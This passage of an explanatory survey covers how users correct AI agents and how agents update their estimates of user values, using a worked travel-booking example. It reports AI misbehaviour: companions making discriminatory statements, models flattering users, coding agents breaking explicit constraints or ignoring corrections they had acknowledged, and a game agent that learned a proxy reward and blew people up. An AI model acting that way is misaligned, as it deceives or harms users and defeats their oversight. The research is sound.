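| Technical | Giving low ratings (9) | One rating may do little, but several can help |
| Argumentative | Reasoning and preaching (11) | It can work for a long time, but takes patience and repetition |
| Argumentative | Gentle persuasion (6) | It can also last, and the companion becomes gentler over many chats |
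| Argumentative | Expressing anger (7) | It sometimes works, but is upsetting even then |
| Character | Changing the character's settings (8) | Discriminatory statements become less likely, but earlier chats can still influence the companion |
| Character | Stepping out of the role-play, steering back to the story, or writing a hint | Stepping out often brings a quick apology, but the bias can return |

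A user might step out of the role-play to write in brackets that a remark was hurtful and ask to get back to the story. A user might also give a hint by describing the reaction they want, for example that the companion "seems to begin realizing its mistake".

These reports describe effects that participants perceived, and Fan and colleagues stress that the findings cover only the short term. The claim that arguing has a lasting effect therefore still needs to be tested. One participant said that companions argue at first and then yield until they fully agree. Language models tend to flatter their users, so agreement is weak evidence that a companion will behave differently next time. The study also can't show how many users try to correct a companion, or how many give up, because of how it selected participants.

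How long a correction lasts probably depends on what it changes. Undoing a reply removes text from the conversation, and arguing with the character adds text. New settings change the character's description, and a low rating may influence later training. One participant had made a companion gentler over many conversations, but said the companion would make discriminatory statements again on a new account. The correction seems to have been stored in the conversation history, so it did not protect other users.

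### Corrections in chat logs

Logs record corrections that people make without a researcher prompting them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Yet 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success, so frequent correction seems to be a normal part of work that mostly succeeds. Language models assigned these labels and scores, and the developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions.

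Users make many corrections without sending a message. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote was in the final version users saved, mainly because users left the rest out. An agent that learned only from users' messages would miss these corrections.

Corrections also become more common as work goes on. *Programming by Chat* (2026) found that, across 11,579 sessions, developers first described the task and its limits, then increasingly reported failures.

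Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes of misalignment. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of them and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request, so the agent wasn't solely to blame.

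In the chat logs that Tang and colleagues analyzed, only 9.33% of episodes ended in a visible resolution, though developers may have fixed the other problems outside the chat. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% required an explicit correction from the user. That high share is less surprising given that the researchers counted an episode only if the developer had objected. They left out values and preferences because they didn't think chat logs could provide reliable evidence of them, so their figures don't measure how often users correct an agent's estimate of their values.

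For ordinary chatbots, researchers often use the categories from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which extracted more than 170,000 examples of feedback from conversations. Users can give negative feedback by repeating or rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to fix it, or asking for something that was missing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two collections. In WildChat, the collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards, but praise was rare.

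These rates are high partly because the definition of negative feedback is broad. It includes asking a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot. Satisfied users may also leave early, so long conversations probably overrepresent unsatisfied users. Larger automated counts are less reliable, because the language model that Liu and colleagues tested found only 36% of the feedback human readers had marked.

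The feedback is also hard to learn from. Some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so rewarding whatever earns praise could make it less safe. Liu and colleagues then trained two models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten using people's complaints. On a test with short questions, this worked better in three of four comparisons than training on answers written without the complaints. On a test with longer, more complex questions, it worked worse in all four.

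Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results underestimate feedback because the language models that judge the answers often miss the improvement. They had a larger and a smaller model revise answers from real conversations, with and without feedback. The larger model's revisions resolved 89% of complaints with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model's resolved 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

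This is a good reason to distrust the judges, but the evidence from real conversations also has problems. The test measured whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human agreement with the test's decisions was also weak (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The planted errors are therefore better evidence that feedback helps.

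The researchers kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of the total. They excluded cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That makes sense for a model that serves everybody, but an agent trying to learn one person's values should keep such corrections.

### Who does the correcting

Users do much of this work. Two participants in the companion study argued with a companion for hours, achieved nothing and came away distressed. Fan and colleagues compare this burden to that of content moderators, who can suffer psychological harm from the material they review. The people a companion insults may also end up correcting it. Most complaints about discrimination seem to have come from women, which may partly explain why misogyny was the most common subject.

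Fan and colleagues also worry that companies could use volunteers' efforts as an excuse for not fixing their products. And since correction takes technical knowledge and emotional energy, people with less of either may benefit less from it. Some participants in the diary study, for instance, chose not to intervene.

Fan and colleagues write that correcting an agent must be voluntary, and that refusing to use a system can be better than repairing it. For a lonely person who depends too much on an AI companion, using it less may help more than making it politer. If a system needs constant correction, its developer might do better to limit or withdraw it.

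The freedom not to correct an agent is worth little if the only alternative is putting up with it. Leaving can also be painful, as it was for a participant who was hurt by an AI companion but couldn't let go of their shared memories. Developers therefore need to provide decent defaults and shouldn't treat a user's silence as approval.

They can also spread the work more fairly. If a correction applies to everyone, one willing user can spare many others the trouble of making it. One participant gave this as a reason for rating replies. But hostile users can exploit shared corrections too, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began making racist statements after Twitter users interacted with it. Developers should therefore check shared corrections before they affect other people.

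Other corrections can come only from the person concerned, because nobody else knows that they are vegan or can't sleep on trains. An agent can make these less of a burden by saving its questions for when the answers matter most. The surveyed developers wanted to hear from their agents before a risky change or when an instruction was unclear. A traveller might welcome one question before the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

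## How an agent changes its estimate after a correction

Once the user has replaced the night train with the day train, the agent has to decide how much to learn from that correction. If it learns nothing, it will propose the night train again, but if it concludes from one choice that this user doesn't care about money, it will overspend on every later trip. The standard method combines a model of how people choose with Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a belief given new evidence.

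### A model of choice

The model assumes that people usually pick the option they value most, but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The value of an option is its score under the person's reward function. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person's choices follow those scores. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. The larger β is, the closer the best option comes to certainty. With only two options, the formula depends on the difference between their values:

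P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Under the formula, people are more likely to pick the worse of two options when the two are close in value, which is plausible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a further justification. Suppose we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. The formula then describes their choices while assuming as little else as possible, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

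The agent doesn't know the person's reward function, so it keeps a list of candidates with a probability for each. After every choice, it applies Bayes' rule:

new P(candidate) ∝ P(choice | candidate) × old P(candidate)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of candidates under which the choice was likely and lowers the probability of the others.

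### The trip in numbers

Suppose the agent scores trips on two features, cost saved and time saved. The overnight train scores (0.8, 0.2) and the day train scores (0.3, 0.7). The agent considers two candidates for the user's weights, "cost-first" (0.8, 0.2) and "time-first" (0.2, 0.8). It starts out 70% confident in cost-first and assumes β is 5.

For a cost-first user, the night train scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the day train 0.38. For a time-first user, the scores are 0.32 and 0.62. The gap is 0.30 either way, so each kind of user picks the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82 and the worse one with probability 0.18. The user picks the day train:

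| Candidate | Before | Probability of picking the day train | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-first | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Time-first | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

One correction has reversed the agent's view of this user, though the agent is still far from certain. The size of the change depends on β. The probability of time-first would have risen only to 0.37 if the agent had assumed a β of 1, but to 0.99 if it had assumed a β of 20.

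On the next trip, the agent therefore proposes a fast, expensive option with features (0.3, 0.7). The user rejects it and picks a slow, cheap daytime coach with features (0.8, 0.2). This is the first choice in reverse, so the agent's estimate for time-first falls from 0.66 back to exactly 0.30, its value before the two corrections.

The agent has also learned that random choice explains the two choices better than either candidate does, though this estimate doesn't show it. A cost-first user would have made the first choice with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.82, so the probability of both is about 0.15. For a time-first user, the two probabilities are swapped and the product is the same. Someone who tossed a coin each time would have made both choices with probability 0.25.

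An agent that also estimates β will detect this. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a β of 5 and a β of 0. After the two corrections, it will assign a 63% probability to the user choosing at random (β = 0), so it will learn less from what the user does next.

That conclusion may be wrong. A thrifty user who can't sleep on trains would reject the night train and then reject the expensive option, without being erratic. We can check this by adding a sleep feature that is 0 for the night train and 1 for the other three options, which all run by day. A user with weights of 0.5 on cost, 0.1 on time and 0.4 on sleep would make both choices with probability 0.53. The agent couldn't consider this explanation because neither candidate had a weight for sleep.

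Other possible explanations are that an employer paid for the first trip or that the user became poorer between the two. The update does not depend on the order of the corrections, so it is the same for a user whose priorities have changed as for one who contradicts themselves.

### Treating all feedback as a choice

People also cancel bookings, give ratings and write complaints. Jeon and colleagues argue that an agent can treat all of these as choices if it knows what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the agent's behavior. Here is how that could look for the travel agent.

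| What the user does | What else they could have done | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the day train from a list | Picked another train on the list | The day train is better than the others |
| Cancels the booking | Let it stand | Having no booking is better than the night train |
| Gives one star | Given a good rating | The night train is worse than the trip they expected |
| Writes "no night trains" | Written something else | Trips by day are better than what other instructions would have led to |

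The third row follows Jeon and colleagues' treatment of reward and punishment. They cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. If so, a user who expected the night train might give it four stars, while a user who expected a flight might give it one star.

Considering what the person could have said also prevents some overly literal readings. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, which is evidence that they want it to go somewhere.

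The agent usually has to guess which alternatives the user considered, so it can easily get them wrong. For example, it might include a cheaper day train that the user never saw.

Once the agent models every kind of feedback as a choice, it can combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as it did for the two trips. Each kind can have its own β, so the agent can give a considered choice from a list more weight than a hasty click. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's values. If the same employer paid for five trips, the agent should not treat them as five separate signs that the user doesn't care about money.

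The agent can also work out which kind of feedback would teach it most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best when the robot knew little, and comparisons became best later for fine-tuning. They also suggest treating the person's choice of feedback as evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead, so they probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

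All of this depends on the model of the person. Jeon and colleagues warn that if that model is wrong, the robot may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Learning from a helpful teacher

So far, the agent has assumed that people choose what they like. But people who know that an agent is learning may instead choose what will teach it best. The robots in the Scout Exploration Game, which had to learn a commander's priorities from yes-or-no answers, took this into account.

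Yuan and colleagues gave the scouts an update in two parts. The first is literal: if the commander accepts a route, the scouts shift their estimate towards the goals that the route serves. The second asks why the commander gave this answer and not another. The scouts imagine every combination of answers the commander could have given and work out where a literal update would have taken their estimate in each case. They assume that a helpful commander tends to choose answers that bring the estimate close to the true values:

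P(answer | true values) ∝ exp(−β₂ × (distance from the updated estimate to the true values)²)

The second coefficient, β₂, represents how reliably the commander picks the most helpful answer. The scouts don't know the true values, so they use the result of the literal update instead. They then take an extra step in the direction that distinguishes the answer they received from the answers they might have expected.

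Suppose the scouts overestimate the importance of saving time and propose a fast route that the commander likes. The commander might still reject it, because accepting it would make the scouts' estimate worse. A scout that takes the rejection literally would conclude that the route was bad, while a scout that expects the commander to teach can infer that its estimate is off. The scouts' estimates improved during the game, but all of them expected teaching, so the comparison between explanation groups doesn't show how much this helped.

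Assuming that a person is teaching can backfire when they aren't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot that knows the pavement is allowed watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, someone who just wants to get across is equally likely to use either, but a teacher would always walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes they are teaching, it will conclude that the grass is off limits, even though they may only be crossing the park.

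Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed. If it interprets the person's behavior literally and assumes that nobody walks on forbidden grass, it lowers that probability to a third. If it expects the person to be teaching, it lowers the probability to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. But if the person was simply crossing the park, the robot that expected teaching has become certain that grass is forbidden because of a choice that wasn't meant to teach it anything.

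The opposite mistake is to read a teacher literally, which wastes some information but is never worse in Milli and Dragan's analysis. Their proof compares the payoffs of four pairings:

teaching person, robot that expects teaching ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, robot that expects teaching

The first pairing beats the second because the robot that expects teaching is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second beats the third because teaching a literal robot works better than behaving ordinarily with it. The third beats the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to an ordinary person. The proof assumes that the person and the robot share a goal, that the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects, and that trying to teach doesn't make the outcome worse.

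Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, participants were meant to teach. They learned that another person would watch their path and that they would earn a bonus for that person's success. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, it did worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it wrongly took teachers literally.

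More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation does more harm to the robot that relies on teaching. Letting that robot estimate how strongly each person was teaching didn't help. They also found that a model can predict people's behavior better and still lead to worse conclusions about what people want.

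These grids were small and had eight possible answers, but the results suggest that a travel agent should read most corrections literally. A user who edits a booking usually wants a better booking, and may not think about what the agent will conclude from the edit.

### When nothing explains the correction

The travel agent with no feature for sleep ended up with a low β, which it took as a sign that the user might be choosing at random. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead uses β to measure the robot's confidence that it understands what the person is telling it, so a low β means that the robot's confidence is low.

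The robot estimates the weights and β together. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, β comes out high for those weights and the robot learns as usual. If none does, β comes out low for all of them. At a β of 0, every set of weights predicts the behaviour equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's estimate where it was. It can then ignore the correction, or stop and ask about it. (The weights need a fixed overall size for this to work, since doubling them has the same effect on the predictions as doubling β.)

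That calculation is too slow for a robot whose arm someone is pushing, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The robot works out how the push changes the features it knows about, such as the height of its hand above the table.
2. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. It compares the two. If the real push took much more effort than necessary, the person was probably trying to change something else.
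4. It adjusts its weights in proportion to the probability that its own features explain the push.

A person who twists a robot's hand to hold a cup upright may also lower the arm a little. If the robot's model includes only height, it would normally infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table. With the shortcut, it treats the twist as an unlikely way to lower the arm and barely changes its estimate.

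Twelve people tried both versions on a real robot arm. In two tasks the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, and in the other two it didn't. The version that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the feature was missing, and there was no significant difference between the versions when it was present. The researchers told participants what to teach, which made the results comparable but also made the corrections more consistent than they might be at home.

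A robot with low confidence avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted. It can also be confident and wrong if a feature it lacks happens to coincide with one it knows. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that a cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that people wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop.

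The same thing happened with the first train. Avoiding the night also saved time, so "time-first" explained the choice well and the agent had no reason to doubt it. The coach was slow but ran by day, so only that choice separated the two explanations. Bobu and colleagues expect robots with more features to need a lot of varied feedback before they notice that something is missing, because a rich set of features can explain almost any single correction.

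Low confidence has several possible causes, and each needs a different response. The person may have been careless, or the robot may lack a feature. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a third possibility, that the robot has the right feature but learned it badly. Suppose a vase always stood on the laptop during training. When someone moves the laptop, the robot can't tell whether it should avoid the laptop or the vase. If it assumes a feature is missing and learns a new one each time this happens, it will accumulate overlapping features, which can lead to further errors. The paper's method, tested on a simulated arm, tries to find out which objects an existing feature depends on and then retrains the feature with the objects in other positions.

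A robot may also be able to tell in advance what it doesn't know. People keep a feature nearly constant across their demonstrations if they care about it and can control it, so the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely. It says in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered people's reward functions significantly better this way than by asking at random. Similarly, a travel agent could notice that a user's bookings vary widely in comfort and ask whether comfort matters.

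What a person says can also help a robot interpret a push. In a robot-arm task in *QuickLAP* (2025), the average error in the learned weights was 0.102 when the robot learned from pushes alone and 0.044 when it also used what the person said. The error was about the same (0.043) when the robot updated its weights from language alone. But the language model that interpreted the remarks had a description of the push, so the push may still have helped.

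### Where a language model keeps a correction

An agent built on a language model usually has no list of candidate weights and no explicit β. It can keep a correction in three places.

| Place | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits into the model's input | The user, in this conversation |
| Stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, whenever the agent retrieves it |
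| The model's weights (its internal parameters, not the weights on features) | Until further training changes them or the developer replaces the model | Everyone who uses that version |

A correction in the conversation takes effect immediately but unreliably. *Seq@K* (2026) examined 842 answers that models had revised after feedback. Annotators judged that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% were unhelpful. In one case, the model correctly refused a request but left out the required reason, and every later attempt only reworded the refusal. A revision that addresses all the feedback can still break something that was right before. If a user asks for a quieter hotel, the agent may find one but lose the early check-in.

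Models also lose track of what users have told them. In *PersonaForge* (2026), users signalled errors in 38.7% of the agent sessions that had more than one user message. Lost context was the largest category, with about 7,000 corrections, compared with 2,100 for a wrong approach and 714 for ignored instructions. The researchers found corrections by searching for typical wording, so these counts are approximate.

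Leaving a mistake in the conversation can even lead the model to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that use tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the transcript, all six became more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, because language models tend to continue recent patterns. The error message sometimes made repetition less likely, but only slightly.

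This result comes from small models given automatic error messages, so it may not apply to a person correcting a large model. If it does, a user who writes "not the night train" leaves the night train in the text, and undoing the proposal or starting a new session might work better. Some of the diarists and companion users described earlier did this of their own accord.

### Remembering a correction without following it

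An agent may store a correction in memory for later sessions and still not act on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 142 cases from long transcripts in which a coding agent had gone against a user's correction. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deletes its temporary files before finishing. The task descriptions didn't mention the users' preferences, so the agent had to get them from its stored memory.

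| What the agent had | Preferences followed (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope, and checks during the work | 70.1% |

Even with the right rules, agents left almost half of the preferences unmet. Some acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plans, then failed to carry it out. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Agents did no better with a selection of the rules than with the whole list, so finding the relevant rule wasn't the main difficulty. Adding clear conditions and checking the work against them improved the results.

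Zhou and colleagues built a system that automatically learns rules from users' corrections. The system decides whether each correction should last and where it applies, compares it with existing rules, and revises or replaces those rules if necessary. Where possible, it also writes a check for whether the agent is following the correction, and tests that check on examples before using it. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or make the agent revise its answer. The user's current instructions take priority over anything the system has learned.

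In one test, simulated users corrected agents on 30 travel-planning tasks, and the agents then handled 60 new ones without corrections. With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents without memory violated 56.2% of the applicable preferences. The TellOnce memory system reduced this to 12.6%, and the best competing system to 15.6%, but that gap is small given how much the results varied between users. TellOnce's advantage was larger with the two weaker models. On a harder set of tasks, TellOnce did much better than the competing systems with all three models, but violations still ranged from 34.7% to 68.8%.

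The method suits preferences that software can check. An agent can verify that it has deleted its files, but it has more difficulty checking whether it has given enough weight to a good night's sleep. Real users may also be less clear and consistent than simulated ones.

Wrong information in an agent's memory can keep causing failures after a user corrects it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that save users' claims in notes that affect later chats. When users took a claim back in conversation, the rate of later failures in one agent fell from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent over two turns to edit its notes worked better in a similar test, lowering the rate from 35.3% to 29.9%, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained. A strong instruction to be careful about what it saved did about as well (29.3%). So if a user's circumstances change,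 telling the agent may not be enough, and it helps to ask it to edit its notes too.

### How far a correction should spread

When a user tells an agent "No night trains", the correction could apply to this trip, to trips before meetings or to every trip. It could also cover night buses, which the user didn't mention. If the agent applies the correction too broadly, it will make new errors, and if it applies it too narrowly, the user will have to repeat it.

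How far it spreads depends on what the agent considers similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot that steals candy. Its owner penalizes it, and the robot should conclude that other things the owner would consider harmful are also off limits, preferably without trying each of them. In the simplest version of their model, with just one scored action and similarities between 0 and 1:

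predicted score of a new action = similarity to the scored action × its score

Suppose the user gives the night train a score of −1. An agent that compares vehicles might rate the day train's similarity to the night train at 0.9 and the night bus's at 0.2, so it will avoid day trains and book night buses. After the same correction, an agent that compares what passengers go through at night will avoid night buses and book day trains.

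Wynn and colleagues show that errors grow as the agent's judgements of how similar actions are depart from the person's. The similarities that matter most are those between new actions and the ones the agent has feedback on. The simulations were based on people's ratings of actions and covered ten aspects of values, such as honesty and fairness. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements took fewer bad actions while learning and did better on actions they hadn't tried. These judgements stayed fixed, so the simulations don't show whether feedback can correct poor ones.

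A correction is at particular risk of spreading too far when developers train it into the model's weights, because training on one kind of request can change the answers to others. *RLVF* (2024) covers learning from verbal feedback without overgeneralizing, and most of its instructions apply only in particular situations, such as focusing on cultural sensitivities when writing travel advice. Developers can also train the model on requests the correction doesn't apply to, paired with the answers it already gives, so that it learns when not to apply the correction.

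Corrections stored outside the weights can also spread too far. In Gao and colleagues' editing experiment, one agent applied a single preference to every summary. TellOnce guards against this by not activating a rule if its scope is unclear, but the user may then have to repeat the correction. Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic couldn't reveal whether an agent followed rules where it shouldn't have, because its 29 checks covered only preferences that applied to the task.

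Users often don't say how broadly a correction applies, and a better update rule can't recover that information. When a user deletes a night train from a travel plan, the agent could ask whether the change is just for this trip or for all trips.

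## Whether corrections can reveal values nobody had anticipated

An agent can ask how broadly a correction applies only if it has some idea of what the correction was about. The travel agent that knew only about cost and time couldn't tell what its corrections were about, so when it couldn't reconcile two of them, it suspected that the user chose at random. Some researchers hope that corrections can reveal missing values, including ones that neither the designers nor the user had thought of.

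### New to whom

People who call a value "unanticipated" may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| The value was new to | Evidence that would show it | What it is easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A copy of the estimate from before the correction has no feature or word for it | A feature that was there with a weight near zero |
| The designers | It is missing from the lists and plans they wrote before anyone used the agent | A value they thought of and left out to keep things simple |
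| The user | The user didn't raise it when asked an open question beforehand, and later recognizes it as their own | A value they had no occasion to mention, or a suggestion they went along with |
| The group | No member had raised it in earlier discussions, and others accept it once they hear it | A value that a few members have always held |

If the travel agent has no feature for sleep, sleep is new to the agent, though the user has long known about it. A language model already has words for almost every value, so a value can be new only in the sense that it was missing from the model's estimate of what this user cares about.

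Showing that a value was new to the user is the hardest, because it requires knowing what the user had in mind before the conversation, and asking about the value may itself introduce it. A value can be called new to a group when none of its members had thought of it, or when only some of them hadn't. Suppose one of four friends doesn't travel on Friday evenings for religious reasons, and the others learn this when she rejects a train. The value is new to the other three, but she already held it, so it would be misleading to report that the agent had "discovered" it.

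### From an odd correction to a named value

The case for discovery through corrections runs in four steps:

1. The agent's features explain the person's corrections badly.
2. The estimate may therefore lack a feature.
3. The agent proposes a candidate that would explain the corrections.
4. The person recognizes the candidate as something they care about, or rejects it.

Suppose the travel agent adds a feature called "overnight travel" to its cost-first estimate and gives it a weight of −0.6. The feature is 1 for the night train and 0 for the other three options.

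| Option | Cost-first score | Score with "overnight travel" |
|---|---|---|
| Night train (rejected) | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Day train (chosen instead) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Fast, expensive option (rejected) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Slow daytime coach (chosen instead) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If the user is thrifty but also avoids nights, they pick the better option both times, each time by a margin of 0.30. With a β of 5, each correction has probability 0.82, and both together have probability 0.67. This explains the corrections better than the old cost-first estimate, which gave both together a probability of 0.15, or random choice, which gave them 0.25.

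But the advantage over random choice is only 2.7 to 1. If the agent had initially considered the new explanation ten times less likely than random choice, it would still consider random choice more likely, and would need three more corrections that fit equally well to change its conclusion. The agent also chose the weight after seeing the corrections. A weight of −1.2 would fit even better (0.81), so two corrections are weak evidence of how strongly the user feels.

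They provide even less information about what the feature should be called. Features for lost sleep, fear of strangers at night, and dislike of the company that runs the night train would all take the same values on these four options, so they fit equally well. The calculation can suggest that something is missing, but someone still has to work out what it is.

### Why accepting and rejecting can't name a value

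If a candidate isn't on the agent's list, it starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it because zero times anything is zero. An agent that considers only cost and time can only shift probability between different mixtures of the two, however often the user accepts or rejects a trip. The scouts in the exploration game had the same limitation because their four goals were fixed.

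A long run of answers that the listed values explain badly can still show that the list is incomplete. The name of the missing value has to come from elsewhere, such as a sentence from the user, a designer who studies the rejected trips, or a language model's guess.

The options also have to differ on the value. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a feedback dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If the two answers in every pair are equally secular or traditional, votes can't show which kind people prefer. Likewise, a user who only sees overnight trains can't show the agent that they would rather travel by day.

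The values people reveal by choosing between chatbot answers can depend heavily on how those answers are produced. Participants in two collections of chatbot conversations, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, the researchers told one model to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A value that one collection could bring out might therefore never appear in the other.

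### Teaching a robot a feature it lacks

An earlier robot arm learned little from a push that its features couldn't explain. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had a robot ask for help at that point:

1. The person pushes the arm, perhaps because it is carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot estimates β and finds that it falls below a threshold.
2. The robot asks for "feature traces". For each one, the person puts the robot's hand where the missing feature is strongest, such as right above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable.
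3. A small neural network learns a score that falls along every trace.
4. The robot adds this score to its features with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and uses it to adjust the weight.

The network learns from pairs of positions, using the formula for choosing between two options with each position's score in place of an option's value. In one set of experiments, traces averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. Learning from ordinary demonstrations is harder because a demonstration mixes what matters with how much it matters relative to everything else.

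An expert taught a real robot arm in three tasks, and the robot came closer to the intended reward function with traces than with demonstrations, regardless of how many of either it received. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces for each feature. On average, their features were less accurate than the expert's, but the difference was not significant. Their features were also far better than an untrained network's.

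Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach, so the features were new only to the robot. The method also assumes that a person who pushes the arm knows what they are trying to correct. The study therefore can't show whether people could teach a feature when they only sense that something is wrong. Even people who can name the missing feature might not know how to demonstrate it if it is as abstract as comfort. The learned feature also has no name, so the robot can act on it but can't tell the next user what it is.

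A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach features one at a time before teaching the robot how to combine them. This approach too works best for people who already know what they care about.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people which example they prefer and which features matter to them. If someone says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system can infer that they may not care about its weight. This inference is sensible when the features are familiar, but it is risky for unanticipated values because people don't mention things that haven't occurred to them.

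### When a learned goal fits the examples but not the value

An agent can tell from a poor fit that something is missing. If it has learned a goal that matches every example for the wrong reason, it has no such sign. A small experiment in "value correction" tested whether an agent could detect this kind of error by itself.

The experiment used a simple video game in which people enter from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles so they can leave on the right. Another command blows up the person in front and anyone nearby. A yellow bar grows with every rescue, and a large yellow frowning face appears after an explosion as a reprimand.

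The agent learned its reward function from recordings of a human who played well. In these recordings, the bar grew whenever someone was saved, so the agent mostly learned to reward the bar's growth. The frowning face covered the same area in yellow and scored even higher. An agent trained on this reward function blew up everyone it could.

To detect the error, the agent compared the highest-scoring moments of its own play with those in the recordings. A classifier, a program that sorts images into groups, could tell the two apart almost immediately. The proposed next step was to show both to a human and ask whether both were successes, but the experiment left this out because it tested what the agent could do without help. Instead, the agent learned a second reward function with the explosions marked as low-scoring. An agent trained on this function drilled constantly, which is close to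 the best strategy.

However, an informal rerun suggests that the agent had changed its behaviour without learning what a rescue was. The corrected reward function still responded to a growing bar with no rescue about as strongly as before (0.60, compared with 0.58 before), and it hardly responded to a rescue during which the bar stayed still. Edited images of such rescues, labelled as successes, raised the response to real rescues and cut the response to the bar alone from 0.52 to 0.19, across a range of sample sizes starting at 40 images. The agent could not have found these images by playing, because in the game the bar always moves when someone is saved.

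One toy game and one rerun are weak evidence, but it is easy to imagine the same mechanism in other settings. If a user rejects every night train, a travel-booking agent will stop booking them, but it may do so without learning that sleep was the reason. It would learn more if the user accepted a night train because it had a quiet private cabin.

### Asking open questions

Language models can ask people what they care about. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, GPT-4 invented cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions.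 Other participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles.

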